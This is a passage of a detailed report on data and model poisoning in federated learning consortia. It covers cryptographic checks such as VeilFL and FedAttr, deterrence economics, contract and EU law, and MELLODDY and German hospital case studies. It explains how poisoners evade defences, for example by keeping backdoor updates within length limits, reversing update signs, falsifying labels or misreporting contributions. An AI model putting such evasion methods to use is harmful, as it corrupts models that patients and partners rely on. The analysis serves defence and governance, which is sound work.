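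Suppose A and B each raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent alone and to 90 together, while C adds nothing. Everybody-Else gives A and B 37.5 per cent of the credit each and C 25 per cent, so it correctly ranks C last but still gives it credit for contributing nothing. C can also increase its share by falsely reporting that its update alone reaches 90 per cent and that the model without it reaches only 50. The scores of A and B then fall, and C's share rises to half.

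The scores did better than leave-one-out on three sets of medical images and CIFAR-10, including at detecting misbehaviour. But Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that members train honestly and lie only about their contributions, if at all. Their method is therefore better suited to a consortium that wants to share out rewards than to one that suspects a poisoner.

### Proving that a hidden update is within limits

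A participant can prove that its update obeys a rule without revealing the update. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) builds on PINE, a 2024 protocol that proves an update's norm is no larger than an agreed maximum. The participant splits each number in its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. Modulo 100, for example, a 3 could become 71 and 32, which add up to 103, equivalent to 3. Neither server can recover the 3 from its own share.

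The participant also sends each server part of a proof that the squares of the update's numbers add up to no more than the limit. The servers check the proof together, and each adds its shares of the accepted updates to a running total. Combining the two totals gives the sum of the accepted updates.

The proof has to rule out oversized updates that pass the length limit only because the arithmetic wraps round. Modulo 100, for example, an update of 10 has a squared length of 100, which wraps round to 0 and would pass any limit. PINE checks that the limit holds for the actual whole numbers as well as for their wrapped values.

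This restores the cap on update length that masking removed. If participants multiply their updates by their weights first, the cap also limits how much they can gain from a false sample count. The consortium must trust the operators of the two servers not to collude, since together they could reconstruct every update. A university and a technology firm might each run one server.

A harmful update can still pass if it stays within the length limit. For example, a malicious hospital can reverse its update without changing the length. A backdoor update within the limit also passes, and a poisoner who takes part in every round can repeat it. An update that the agreed program correctly computes from false labels passes too, unless the labels make it unusually long. Mishra and colleagues explicitly state that their system isn't meant to prevent harmful updates within the limit.

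### Naming a member only after repeated faults

VeilFL is meant to hide which members took part in a round while still letting the consortium identify a repeat offender. It works in five steps.

1. Each member receives an anonymous credential containing a secret number that only the member knows.
2. In each round, the member uses this number to create a pseudonym. The pseudonym changes every round, so the servers can detect two submissions from one member in the same round but can't follow a member from round to round.
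3. If the servers reject an update as too long, or find a duplicate, both sign a record of the fault and enter it in a public log.
4. A tracing committee decrypts a tag on the faulty submission. All of one member's faults have the same tag, but the tag doesn't identify the member.
5. Once the log contains an agreed number of faults with the same tag, a second committee converts the tag into an entry in the membership directory, and the organisation that issued the credentials looks up the name.

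Suppose the agreed number is three and one hospital submits overlong updates in rounds 12, 19 and 31. After round 12, the consortium knows only that someone exceeded the limit. After round 19, it knows that the same member has done so twice. It learns the hospital's name after round 31. Mishra and colleagues include the delay because an honest member may exceed the limit by accident. Nobody decrypts the tags on accepted updates, and an honest member that submits once per round can't be blamed for a fault it didn't cause, provided the servers follow the protocol.

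The computation is fast. In a prototype, creating a submission took about 2 milliseconds, verifying it took 3, and either stage of identification took less than 5. The organisational requirements are harder for a consortium of ten hospitals to meet. It needs two independent servers, an honest issuer, a reliable log and two committees with no members in common.

Most consortia also have little use for the anonymity, because the partners already know that everyone takes part in every round. They could use PINE alone and have each member submit under its own name. The servers would then know immediately whose update failed the check, without learning its contents, and the consortium agreement could state how many failures justify an audit. In either design, a poisoner that stays within the limit never triggers a fault.

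### Tracing who trained on marked text

Zhang and colleagues designed FedAttr for a publisher that licenses text to several institutions and wants to find out which of them broke the licence by using the text to train a shared model. The text carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that passes into any model trained on it. Secure aggregation hides which participant's update introduced the pattern.

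FedAttr estimates one participant's update by subtracting a sum of updates that excludes it from a sum that includes it. For example, the sum for hospitals 1, 2 and 4 minus the sum for hospitals 1 and 3 equals hospital 4's update, plus hospital 2's, minus hospital 3's. Averaging these differences over many random choices of partners tends to cancel the other hospitals' updates. The publisher then tests how much the estimated update strengthens the watermark in the model, adds up the results over several rounds and divides the total by the square root of the number of rounds.

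In the main five-round experiments, the three participants out of ten that had used watermarked text scored more than 3.3 on average in each round, while the others stayed between −1.2 and 1.2. Over five rounds, a score of 3.3 per round gives a combined score of 7.4, and 1.2 gives 2.7, so a threshold of 4 separates the two groups. FedAttr found all three participants and accused nobody else, with two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates. It added 6.3 per cent to the training time. When the participants' data differed sharply, it found only 67 per cent of those that had used watermarked text, and when the data differed even more, it wrongly accused 11 per cent of the others.

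Its claim to preserve secrecy is weaker. In each of five rounds, the experiment used 100 sums of that round's ten updates. Ten suitable sums are enough to work out all ten updates exactly. In the example with hospitals A, B and C, the two pairs that include A have sums of 8 and 1, and the third pair has a sum of 3. A's update must therefore be (8 + 1 − 3)/2 = 3, and the other two follow. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what one estimate reveals about one participant, but it doesn't cover a coordinator that combines all the sums.

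FedAttr also assumes that participants follow the protocol and that someone knows what pattern to look for. A consortium that has discovered a backdoor trigger could use it in place of the watermark and measure how much each estimated update strengthens the backdoor. This could work against an employee who mislabelled records but ran the agreed program. It would be less reliable against an employee who controls the updates and can send different ones for different sums.

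### Checking updates inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally read or change. Through a process called remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program running there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer, and others check the signature to confirm that the machine is running the version they agreed on before they send it any data.

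If the coordinator's server has such an area, participants can encrypt their updates so that only the agreed program can read them. The program can then apply the median, compare each member's update with its earlier ones or calculate FLForensics scores, and release only the combined model and the name of any suspect. This hides individual updates from the coordinator's staff while still allowing robust aggregation. Honest updates will still differ, however, so a median among five hospitals will still discard much of what the children's hospital contributes.

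Protected hardware at the participants' sites can instead run the training program, which signs each update with a key that only it can use. An Org Admin could then no longer reverse an update's sign or install a filter that adds poison, because the altered update would lack a valid signature. The program could also count the records itself, which would stop a hospital from typing in a false total.

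The program can't verify that the records are true. If a hospital gives it invented patients, duplicate films or false labels, it will correctly compute and sign a poisoned update. An auditor would still have to compare the records with the patients' charts.

Members also have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, for example by measuring a program's timing or memory use, or tampering with the hardware. The risk is greater at a participant's site than at the coordinator's, because a malicious participant has the machine in its own building and can spend as long as it likes attacking it.

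### Opening one update in a dispute

Ordinary pairwise masks can also provide some accountability if the participants keep the right records. Suppose hospital A signs its masked message of 60, the coordinator stores it, and the finished model later turns out to contain a backdoor. B and C can give an auditor the masks they shared with A in that round, 40 and 17. The auditor subtracts them from 60 and gets A's update, 3, without A's cooperation. B's and C's updates stay secret because the auditor doesn't know the mask they share with each other.

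B could frame A by claiming that their shared mask was 50, which would make A's update look like −7. To prevent this, both members of each pair can sign a hash of their mask at the start of every round. The auditor can then reject any mask that doesn't match the signed hash. If the consortium also uses a common mask, as MELLODDY did, any partner can supply it.

To trace a backdoor, the auditor will usually need to compare updates from more than one member. The consortium could let the auditor open everyone's updates for a few rounds, or have a program in protected hardware open them and report only the scores. Either way, the updates stay hidden unless there is a dispute. The threat of an audit might deter a poisoner, but only if someone is likely to notice the poison.

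### Choosing a method

| Method | What it reveals | Whom members must trust | Cost | Who can still poison the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGT | Sums for small groups | The coordinator, not to combine them with other sums | About twice the communication in a test round | Anyone who behaves well during the tests or plants an unknown backdoor |
| Proof of length | Whether an update is within the limit | Two servers, not to collude | A second server and a proof for each update | Anyone who stays within the limit |
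| VeilFL | A name, after repeated faults | Two servers, an issuer, a log and two committees | Milliseconds of computing, but much organisation | Anyone who stays within the limit |
| FedAttr | Many overlapping sums | The coordinator, not to solve for the updates | 6.3 per cent more time | Anyone whose pattern is unknown |
| Protected hardware at the coordinator | The combined model and any suspects | The manufacturer and the program's reviewers | Suitable processors and some speed | Anyone whose update looks ordinary |
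| Protected hardware at each site | That the agreed program ran | The same, and the site's physical security | Suitable processors everywhere | Anyone who falsifies records |
| Opening masks in a dispute | Chosen updates, to an auditor | The auditor | Storing signed messages | Anyone whose poison goes unnoticed |

For a consortium of five, the group methods reveal too much. A length limit on updates, combined with the option of opening them in a dispute, would suit it better. The limit stops the crudest attacks, and an auditor can examine the stored messages later. Protected hardware at the coordinator allows more thorough checks if the members accept relying on its manufacturer. A group of 15 or more with broadly similar data could also consider FedGT.

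A rogue radiologist or data manager can get past nearly all of these methods by falsifying labels and letting colleagues run the agreed program. The resulting update usually has an ordinary length, and it carries a valid signature. To catch that person, the partners need access to the hospital's charts and staff logs, which cryptography can't give them.

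## When do contracts, audits and liability deter a participant?

Partners can inspect a hospital's charts and staff logs only if the hospital has agreed to it or a court orders it. Agreements and courts also provide the penalties that make it worthwhile to trace a poisoner. Sceptics rely heavily on these penalties when they argue that contracts rule out poisoning by institutions. Whether they are right depends on how large the penalty is and how likely the poisoner is to suffer it.

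### The deterrence condition

Suppose a participant cares only about money and would gain G from poisoning the model. It pays the penalty F only if somebody notices the corruption (with probability p_1), the partners then work out who caused it (p_2), and a court or the consortium then imposes the penalty (p_3). The threat deters the participant if

p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × F > G

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968. If the gain is €2 million and the penalty is €20 million, the combined chance has to exceed 10 per cent to deter a participant.

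| Noticing | Naming | Sanction | Combined chance | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | €2.5 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% | €0.5 million | No |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | €2 million | Break-even |
| 9% | 100% | 100% | 9% | €1.8 million | No |

The second row could describe a consortium that hides its members' updates and so can rarely name a culprit. It would need a penalty of more than €80 million to deter members again. The last row could describe a backdoor that nobody is looking for. Perfect tracing and a reliable court don't help there, because the partners seldom discover the backdoor.

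The participant acts on its own estimate of these chances. A hospital that has never been audited will probably estimate p_1 as close to zero, even if the agreement allows audits.

Expulsion can be a large penalty and doesn't require a court. If the shared model saves a member €3 million a year and the project has five years left, expulsion costs that member €15 million. Suppose the consortium has a 50% chance of noticing poisoning, a 50% chance of then identifying the member responsible, and always expels a member it identifies. The expected penalty is then €3.75 million. In the project's last year it falls to €0.75 million, so a member that would behave well for four years might poison the model in the fifth.

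### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers also study participants who cheat only when they expect to get away with it. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the "covert adversary", a middle case between the honest-but-curious participant and one that will do anything. Cheating is still possible under their protocols, but honest parties are guaranteed to catch any attempt with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor.

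One way to deter cheating is to make a party prepare more work than its partner needs. Suppose A must prepare a scrambled version of a calculation, and B can't see whether it is correct. A prepares ten versions, B picks nine at random, and A unscrambles those nine for inspection. They use the tenth. If A corrupts one version, it escapes detection only if B leaves that one unopened, so the deterrence factor, or the chance of catching A, is 90 per cent. With two versions it is 50 per cent, but there is much less work to do.

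B then knows that A cheated but can't prove it to a judge. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi addressed this in *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012). In their protocol, A signs its messages before it can learn which versions B will inspect, so it can't back out after learning that it will be caught. A corrupted version signed by A is a certificate of cheating that anyone can check, and B can't forge one against an honest partner. Later researchers made these certificates smaller and the protocols faster.

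A consortium could apply the same idea to audits by having every hospital sign a hash of its data and its update in each round before an auditor chooses which rounds to rerun. If the auditor picks each round with a probability of 5 per cent, a hospital that alters its updates in 20 rounds has a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will be rerun, but a hospital that plants a backdoor in a single round has only a 5 per cent chance. If a rerun always identifies the culprit and sanctions follow half the time, the auditor would have to rerun more than a fifth of all rounds to deter a one-round attack in the €2 million example.

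These cryptographic protocols catch a participant that departs from the agreed procedure, but they let each participant choose its own input. A hospital that trains correctly on false labels hasn't cheated by the protocol's definition, so the auditor still has to compare the labels with patient charts.

### Withheld pay and forfeited deposits

Castillo, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *FLEDGE*, build a financial penalty into the training software. Members send encrypted models to a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can rewrite. Two programs on it, called smart contracts, carry out each round:

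1. They measure the angle between each member's model and the current shared model.
2. They plot how these measurements cluster and divide the members into groups at the low points of the curve.
3. They average the models in the group closest to the shared model and discard the others.
4. They pay each member of that group (R − R_C)/(T × m), where R is the reward for the whole training session, R_C the part reserved for running the aggregation, T the number of rounds and m the number of members in the group. Everyone else gets nothing for that round.

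If R is €1 million, R_C is €100,000 and training takes 100 rounds, ten members earn €900 each per round. When the software flags one of them, the other nine earn €1,000 each. The flagged member loses €900 per round, or €90,000 if it is flagged in every round. This might discourage a participant that joined for the pay, but it would do little to deter one that stood to gain €2 million.

In tests where half the participants were attackers, the filter cut the success rate of the main backdoor attack from at least 98 per cent to at most 2.4 per cent across three image datasets and one dataset of Reddit posts. It hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

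The filter's mistakes would cost members money, though. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who evades the filter keeps getting paid. The reported payments suggest that honest members can also lose pay. With a tenth of the participants malicious, the rest should have received 111 per cent of their normal pay, but in one round those who were paid received 140 per cent. By the payment formula, only about 71 per cent of participants were paid in that round, although 90 per cent were honest. Each member also has a small reason to want the filter to flag its partners, because its own pay then rises.

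A forfeited deposit, which FLEDGE doesn't use, would be a heavier penalty. If the software flags a poisoner half the time and takes the deposit automatically, the deposit has to exceed €4 million to outweigh a €2 million gain. But if the software also flags an honest member 5 per cent of the time in each round, that member has a 64 per cent chance of losing its €4 million over 20 rounds. Even at 0.1 per cent per round, the chance is 2 per cent and the expected loss about €80,000, which may be more than a children's hospital would pay to join.

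It would be safer to have an independent party hold the deposits and release them only after an audit and an arbitrator's decision. The software's alarm would then start an investigation but would not by itself cost anyone money.

### What consortium agreements cover

Malpetti and colleagues write that the legal frameworks of these consortia are "rarely discussed" in the literature. They describe a European pilot study whose partners signed agreements like those for a multi-centre clinical trial, and another consortium whose data owners signed a joint controller agreement. In both accounts, the main concern is protecting patients' data.

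*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent advice. It recommends a written agreement that sets out the members' roles under data-protection law, who may see the code and the model, how a committee decides on access requests, what happens when a patient or an institution withdraws, and how members report incidents. Most of these clauses would need additions before they could help deter a poisoner.

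| Clause | Usual purpose | Useful addition against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection roles | Decides who answers to patients and regulators | A promise to the partners that records, labels and sample counts are accurate |
| Intellectual property | Divides ownership of the model and any profits | Loss of these rights after proven poisoning |
| Audit | Records who used the data and which version of the model ran | A right to compare labels with charts and to read staff logs |
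| Withdrawal | Lets patients and institutions leave | A duty to keep evidence, and liability that continues after a member has left |
| Incident reporting | Tells partners about leaks | A duty to report suspected corruption by a deadline |

Ellrott and colleagues advise consortia to document a "breach/poisoning response plan" that covers returning to an earlier version of the model and when members must remove a contribution from it. But no published consortium agreement seems to mention poisoning, although most agreements are private and some may well do so. The checklist of legal steps from Malpetti and colleagues includes ethical approval, data-protection advice, intellectual property and audit trails, but no sanction for corrupting the model.

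A response plan can deter a poisoner by reducing its gain, even though the plan contains no penalty. If the partners can restore a clean model within days, a poisoner that expected €2 million from a year of their errors might get only €400,000. An expected penalty of €500,000 would then be enough to deter it.

### Contract law and computer crime in two countries

Partners who sue for breach of contract normally recover only their losses. Courts don't multiply the award to make up for the fact that most poisoners escape, although deterrence would require it. A poisoner with a 12.5 per cent chance of having to pay is deterred only if the award is more than eight times its gain.

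The partners could write a fixed penalty into the agreement, but courts limit such clauses. In New York, the sum must be reasonably proportionate to the probable loss. English courts have been more flexible since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed, which can include deterring breaches. A €20 million penalty in a €3 million project might therefore be more likely to be upheld in London than in New York, though it would be risky in either.

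The partners also have to prove their case, usually by showing that the defendant more likely than not broke the agreement. A detector's alarm alone will rarely prove this, because most alarms are false when poisoners are rare. A signed update that the hospital can't reproduce from its preserved data is much better evidence. If the agreement explicitly requires reproducible updates, the partners don't need to prove intent.

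Criminal law adds the threat of prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer "without authorization". Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program, which a poisoned update could well cause. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if the losses reach $5,000 within a year or the damage could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

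An insider might object that the consortium authorised it to send updates. Michael Thomas, who ran the computer systems of a Texas software company, made a similar argument after he deleted more than 600 files and disabled backups before resigning in 2011. He said that his job gave him permission to delete files and disable backups. A federal appeal court upheld his conviction in 2017 because nobody had given him permission to cause the damage, and he had to pay his employer more than $130,000. Other parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are less useful against insiders. In 2021, in the case of a police officer who took money to search a database, the US Supreme Court held that misusing information one is entitled to obtain doesn't amount to exceeding authorised access.

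In the United Kingdom, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair, or reckless about impairing, a program or the reliability of data. The maximum sentence is again ten years. An English court considered consent in 2006, after a teenager sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. He argued that anyone with a mail server consents to receiving email. The court held that this consent didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a coordinator that invites updates doesn't consent to updates sent to sabotage the model.

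Neither case concerned a machine-learning model, and prosecuting one that did would be harder. An institution can authorise any activity on its own computers, so the charge would have to concern damage to the coordinator's or the partners' systems. The prosecutor would also have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. The quashed LIBOR convictions show that this can be difficult when the defendant had room for judgement.

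### European data-protection and AI rules

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), joint controllers must agree on who performs which duties, but a patient can exercise their rights against any of them.

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles patients to compensation for damage caused by an infringement. Each controller involved in the processing and responsible for the damage is liable to the patient for the full amount. If five hospitals are responsible for €100,000 of damage, the patient can collect all of it from one of them. That hospital can then recover the other hospitals' shares from them. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the damage.

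Fines for breaking the regulation's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum is at least as high as the penalty in the deterrence example, but poisoning doesn't necessarily break those principles. An employee who changes diagnoses in patients' records breaks them by making personal data inaccurate, while an administrator who reverses the sign of an update may leave every record accurate and disclose nothing. Patients or regulators would then have to argue that the hospital failed to secure its processing, or that the model's later output about a patient was itself inaccurate personal data.

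The cybersecurity rule in the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The rule, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, also covers attacks on pre-trained components used in training, which the Act calls model poisoning.

This wording fits a consortium poorly. A hospital that falsifies its labels manipulates the training data, but one that alters its update may have touched neither the data nor a pre-trained component, unless a court counts the shared model used to start each round as such a component. Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", whereas a participant is an authorised partner. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings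 in these provisions.

The Act places the duty on the provider of the finished system, so it punishes a consortium for weak defences more readily than it punishes the poisoner. The Act could still help deter poisoning, because a provider that risks a fine has a reason to insist on audits.

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as many medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a group of banks training a fraud detector may never have to meet the requirement. Models used only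 for scientific research, as in early drug discovery, are also likely to fall outside the Act.

No one has settled what a sufficient defence would be, either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding requirement. Until a standard covers poisoning, a consortium has to decide for itself whether a defence such as a cap on update length is enough.

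### Who pays when nobody can name the culprit?

Suppose a shared model classifies a marked X-ray as healthy, a patient with pneumonia goes untreated, and the investigators can't tell which of five hospitals planted the backdoor. The patient may still be able to recover damages under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the EU's product liability rules. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

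The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not who was at fault. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

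The patient's claim is against the manufacturer. This includes anyone who develops a product, has one developed and markets it under their own name, or develops one for their own use. In a consortium, the manufacturer could be a company that sells the finished model, a joint legal entity or the hospitals themselves. A hospital that substantially modifies the model outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. If several parties are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full sum from any of them. A contract can't remove the patient's right to claim, and the manufacturer can't reduce the award by showing that a third party contributed to the harm.

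The Directive doesn't settle whether a hospital's update is a "component" of the product. The definition includes intangible items, so a court might treat the update as a component. The poisoner would then be liable to the patient as the maker of a defective component. But somebody would still have to show which component was defective, and secure aggregation could make that impossible.

A manufacturer isn't liable for a hidden backdoor if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A consortium that skipped well-known tests would struggle to use this defence, but it might succeed if the consortium had looked for triggers and missed an unusually well-hidden one. The patient would then need another route, such as a negligence claim against the hospital that treated them.

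If the manufacturer pays, it can try under national law to recover the money from others who are liable. If no culprit is named, the members will probably share the cost. Suppose the five hospitals split €5 million in compensation equally. A poisoner that gained €2 million would pay €1 million and still be €1 million ahead, while its four innocent partners would pay €4 million between them. This compensates the patient but does little to deter the poisoner, whose share would fall to €500,000 in a group of ten.

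Sharing the cost gives every honest member a reason to pay for better evidence. The consortium agreement could also adopt a version of the Directive's rule on disclosure. A hospital that failed to produce its preserved data, signed hashes or staff logs would bear the loss unless it could show that its update was sound. This would raise the chance of naming a culprit, but it could also punish a hospital that had merely kept poor records.

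The partners can't use the Directive to recover their own losses. It compensates natural persons for death and injury, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes at all. The cost of retraining a model is left to the consortium agreement.

EU politicians disagree about whether victims of AI need more help than this. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

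### Insiders whom contracts barely deter

An intruder has signed no contract and may live in a country that won't extradite suspects. If the partners have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the corruption and a 50 per cent chance of then tracing it to the right hospital, and the police have a 1 per cent chance of then arresting the intruder, the combined chance is 0.25 per cent. Deterring an intruder who stands to gain €2 million would then take a penalty equivalent to €800 million.

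The agreement can still influence how well the hospital protects itself. Suppose better security costs €100,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a harmful intrusion from 3 to 1 per cent. A hospital that thinks only of its own costs will buy it if an intrusion would cost it more than €5 million. If the agreement caps each member's liability at €1 million, the hospital saves money by leaving its systems as they are. Data-protection law, by contrast, encourages better security. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about Bulgaria's hacked tax agency, that an organisation can't avoid liability merely because outsiders broke in, but has to prove that it was not in any way responsible.

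Dismissal and a bad reference don't much threaten employees who are about to leave, and few of them could pay a large damages award. ByteDance won only a small part of what it claimed from its former intern. Prison remains a serious threat, but an angry person may not weigh it carefully, as the Thomas case suggests.

The partners may not be able to recover the money from the employer either. In 2014, an internal auditor at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 of its employees. He went to prison, but the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that Morrisons wasn't liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter about data-protection claims in 2024, holding that a company can't escape liability just by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. A consortium can avoid the uncertainty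 between partners with a contract clause that makes each member liable for what its staff do, whatever their motives.

Hospitals can also revoke a departing administrator's certificate and signing keys before the notice period begins, and require a second person to approve changes to training code. A backdoor may not be discovered until long after its author has left. Patients generally have ten years to begin a claim under the Directive, so a consortium has good reason to keep its logs and signed updates for at least that long.

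A failing firm can't pay a penalty larger than its remaining assets. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". If the firm has €1 million left, a €20 million penalty clause can take at most €1 million from it, and expulsion does little to deter a company that expects to close. Even if it were certain to be caught, losing €1 million wouldn't outweigh a €2 million gain from poisoning unless the partners could also recover that gain, which the firm may already have paid out to creditors. If its poisoning later harms patients, they can claim compensation from the other liable members, who will then be unable to recover the firm's share.

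A deposit paid in advance could in principle deter a firm close to collapse, since the money is safe even if the firm fails. But if the firm had a 12.5 per cent chance of losing its deposit, the sum would have to exceed €16 million, and few struggling companies could raise that. Insurance could not replace the deposit, because insurers generally refuse to pay for a policyholder's deliberate wrongdoing. A more practical clause would require members to disclose serious financial trouble and let the consortium suspend their updates when they do.

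## Which protections do working consortia use?

Few consortia have published which of the many available technical defences and contract clauses they chose. The best-documented case is MELLODDY, which trained models on drug companies' confidential data for three years. Eight German university hospitals have published a study that used real patients' scans, and the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has built a prototype network. Swift, the member-owned network that carries payment messages between banks, has run a trial with artificial payments, and Canada is still developing its platform. A missing safeguard matters more in a project that uses real data than in a trial with artificial data.

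### MELLODDY's ten drug companies

The ten companies worked with academic laboratories and technology firms under the European Union's Innovative Medicines Initiative. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the main training data were about 100 million laboratory measurements covering some 20 million compounds. The companies trained models once a year, and the third year's training took 219 training plans and almost $1.2 million of computing.

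The risk analysis covered two kinds of attacker, the companies and the coordinator. Its method included tampering as well as theft, but the project treated every attacker as honest-but-curious because it expected a poisoner to hurt mostly itself.

Each company ran its part of the platform in its own Amazon cloud account, which only that company's designated contact could enter. Two technology firms, Kubermatic and Owkin, managed the central accounts. Kubermatic handled software versions and digital certificates, and Owkin ran the server that combined the updates. The companies disconnected their networks from the internet before uploading any data. If something broke, outside engineers could advise the contact but could not access the machine themselves.

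MELLODDY controlled its code strictly. An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole platform. Security experts at every company then reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners signed off. After the audit, at least three companies had to check every code change for security problems before it went live. These checks would have made it hard for a developer at one company to add code that leaked data or sabotaged training at all ten.

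These reviews covered the code and the cloud setup, but they could not show whether a company's records were true. The companies prepared their data with a jointly approved manual and a shared program, MELLODDY Tuner, which checked that measured activity values were plausible. The check could catch a value recorded in the wrong unit, but probably not an invented value within the normal range. Each company also ran the program on its own premises and decided which laboratory tests to include.

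A company's administrators might also have altered an update before masking it. The platform supported integrity checks on registered items such as algorithms, but Oldenhof and colleagues don't mention protected hardware that would have proved to the partners what a company's machine was running.

The coordinator combined the updates so that every data point counted equally, which gave companies with more data more influence. The platform also supported weights that would have made the companies' contributions more equal, but the default weights produced a better model. Because masks hid each company's update, the coordinator couldn't have taken the median of the updates or filtered any out.

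MELLODDY had one useful safeguard against a bad shared model, although it was meant to improve accuracy. For each prediction task, a company could compare its own models with the shared ones on a separate data set and keep the best. A company could therefore have avoided a shared model that poisoning had made worse at predicting liver toxicity, for example, but it would not have detected a backdoor this way.

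The last phase of each yearly run was more exposed to poisoning. In the first phase, the companies trained on 60 per cent of their data and tested on 20 per cent. In the second, they trained on 80 per cent and tested on the rest. In the third, they trained on all of it, which left none for testing. Oldenhof and colleagues assume that the final models were better because they were trained on more data. If a company had behaved honestly in the first two phases and then poisoned the third, the final model would not have been tested until the company's partners compared its predictions with new laboratory results.

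Subtle damage would have been hard to notice in any phase, because the benefit of collaborating was small. In classifying molecules, the shared models typically closed 4 per cent of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. If a company's own model scored 0.60 out of 1, the shared model would score 0.616. A poisoner that reduced this to 0.608 would halve the benefit, but its partners would still see an improvement.

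### Eight German university hospitals

*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 8,104 heart scans from eight hospitals. The models help doctors plan the replacement of a narrowed heart valve by marking anatomical points, including three "hinge points" that determine the size of the artificial valve.

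In their threat model, the researchers "assume an honest environment". They acknowledge that dishonest members could corrupt the training, but they expect honesty because the hospitals know one another and share a research goal. Members of the breast cancer network in which Roger Poisson falsified records for 13 years also knew one another and shared a research goal.

Most of the security measures kept outsiders away from the server at Heidelberg University. The hospitals encrypted their connections with keys they received before training, and each logged in with its own username and password. The server accepted connections only from listed internet addresses. Every connection had to start inside a hospital's network, so the server couldn't trigger anything there without the hospital noticing. These measures would stop a stranger from posing as a member, but they wouldn't stop a member from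 logging in normally and sending a poisoned update.

The server combined the hospitals' models over 20 rounds with a variant of federated averaging. Tölle and colleagues left cryptographic protection and the addition of noise for later work, and relied instead on large data sets and their training method to limit what the finished model would reveal. Without cryptographic protection, the coordinator could read every hospital's update. It could have compared the updates or taken their median, but they don't report that it did either.

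#### A check that found mislabelled points

The hospitals compared their labels without sharing any images. Hearts have broadly similar anatomy, so the labelled points should form similar patterns at every site. The researchers aligned two of the hinge points across patients and plotted where each hospital had placed two further points, on the thin wall called the membranous septum. The plot showed that someone had swapped the labels for the upper and lower points. The trained model never confused the two points in its predictions.

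In one consortium, annotators from the participating hospitals each labelled 20 public scans, and their points lay an average of 2.6 mm from the group's mean position. This is one of the few published checks from a real consortium that could also expose deliberate data poisoning, but it would miss small changes. Labels differed systematically between hospitals even though everyone had received the same written and video instructions, so a hospital that moved every point by 2 mm in the same direction could look like one with slightly different habits.

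#### Fewer trainers than members

One hospital could have more influence than the group's size suggests, because few hospitals had labelled every kind of point. Seven had labelled the hinge points, and the researchers reserved two of those hospitals for testing, which left five to train the model. Only three had labelled the septum. The researchers reserved one for testing, so two hospitals trained the septum model, which is too few for any robust aggregation rule. The larger contributor supplied between 53 and 78 per cent of the labelled scans.

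The researchers then used these models to label the thousands of scans that nobody had labelled by hand, and trained a larger model on the results. A hospital that corrupted a few dozen septum labels could therefore have affected the labels on thousands of scans at other hospitals. The final step, which adjusted the model's output layers using the doctors' labels, might have corrected some of this damage, unless those labels were false too.

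Testing each model at hospitals that hadn't trained it was a real safeguard. If a training hospital had lowered the model's general accuracy, these tests would probably have shown it. But only one or two hospitals tested each model, so they would probably have missed a backdoor triggered by another hospital's scanner.

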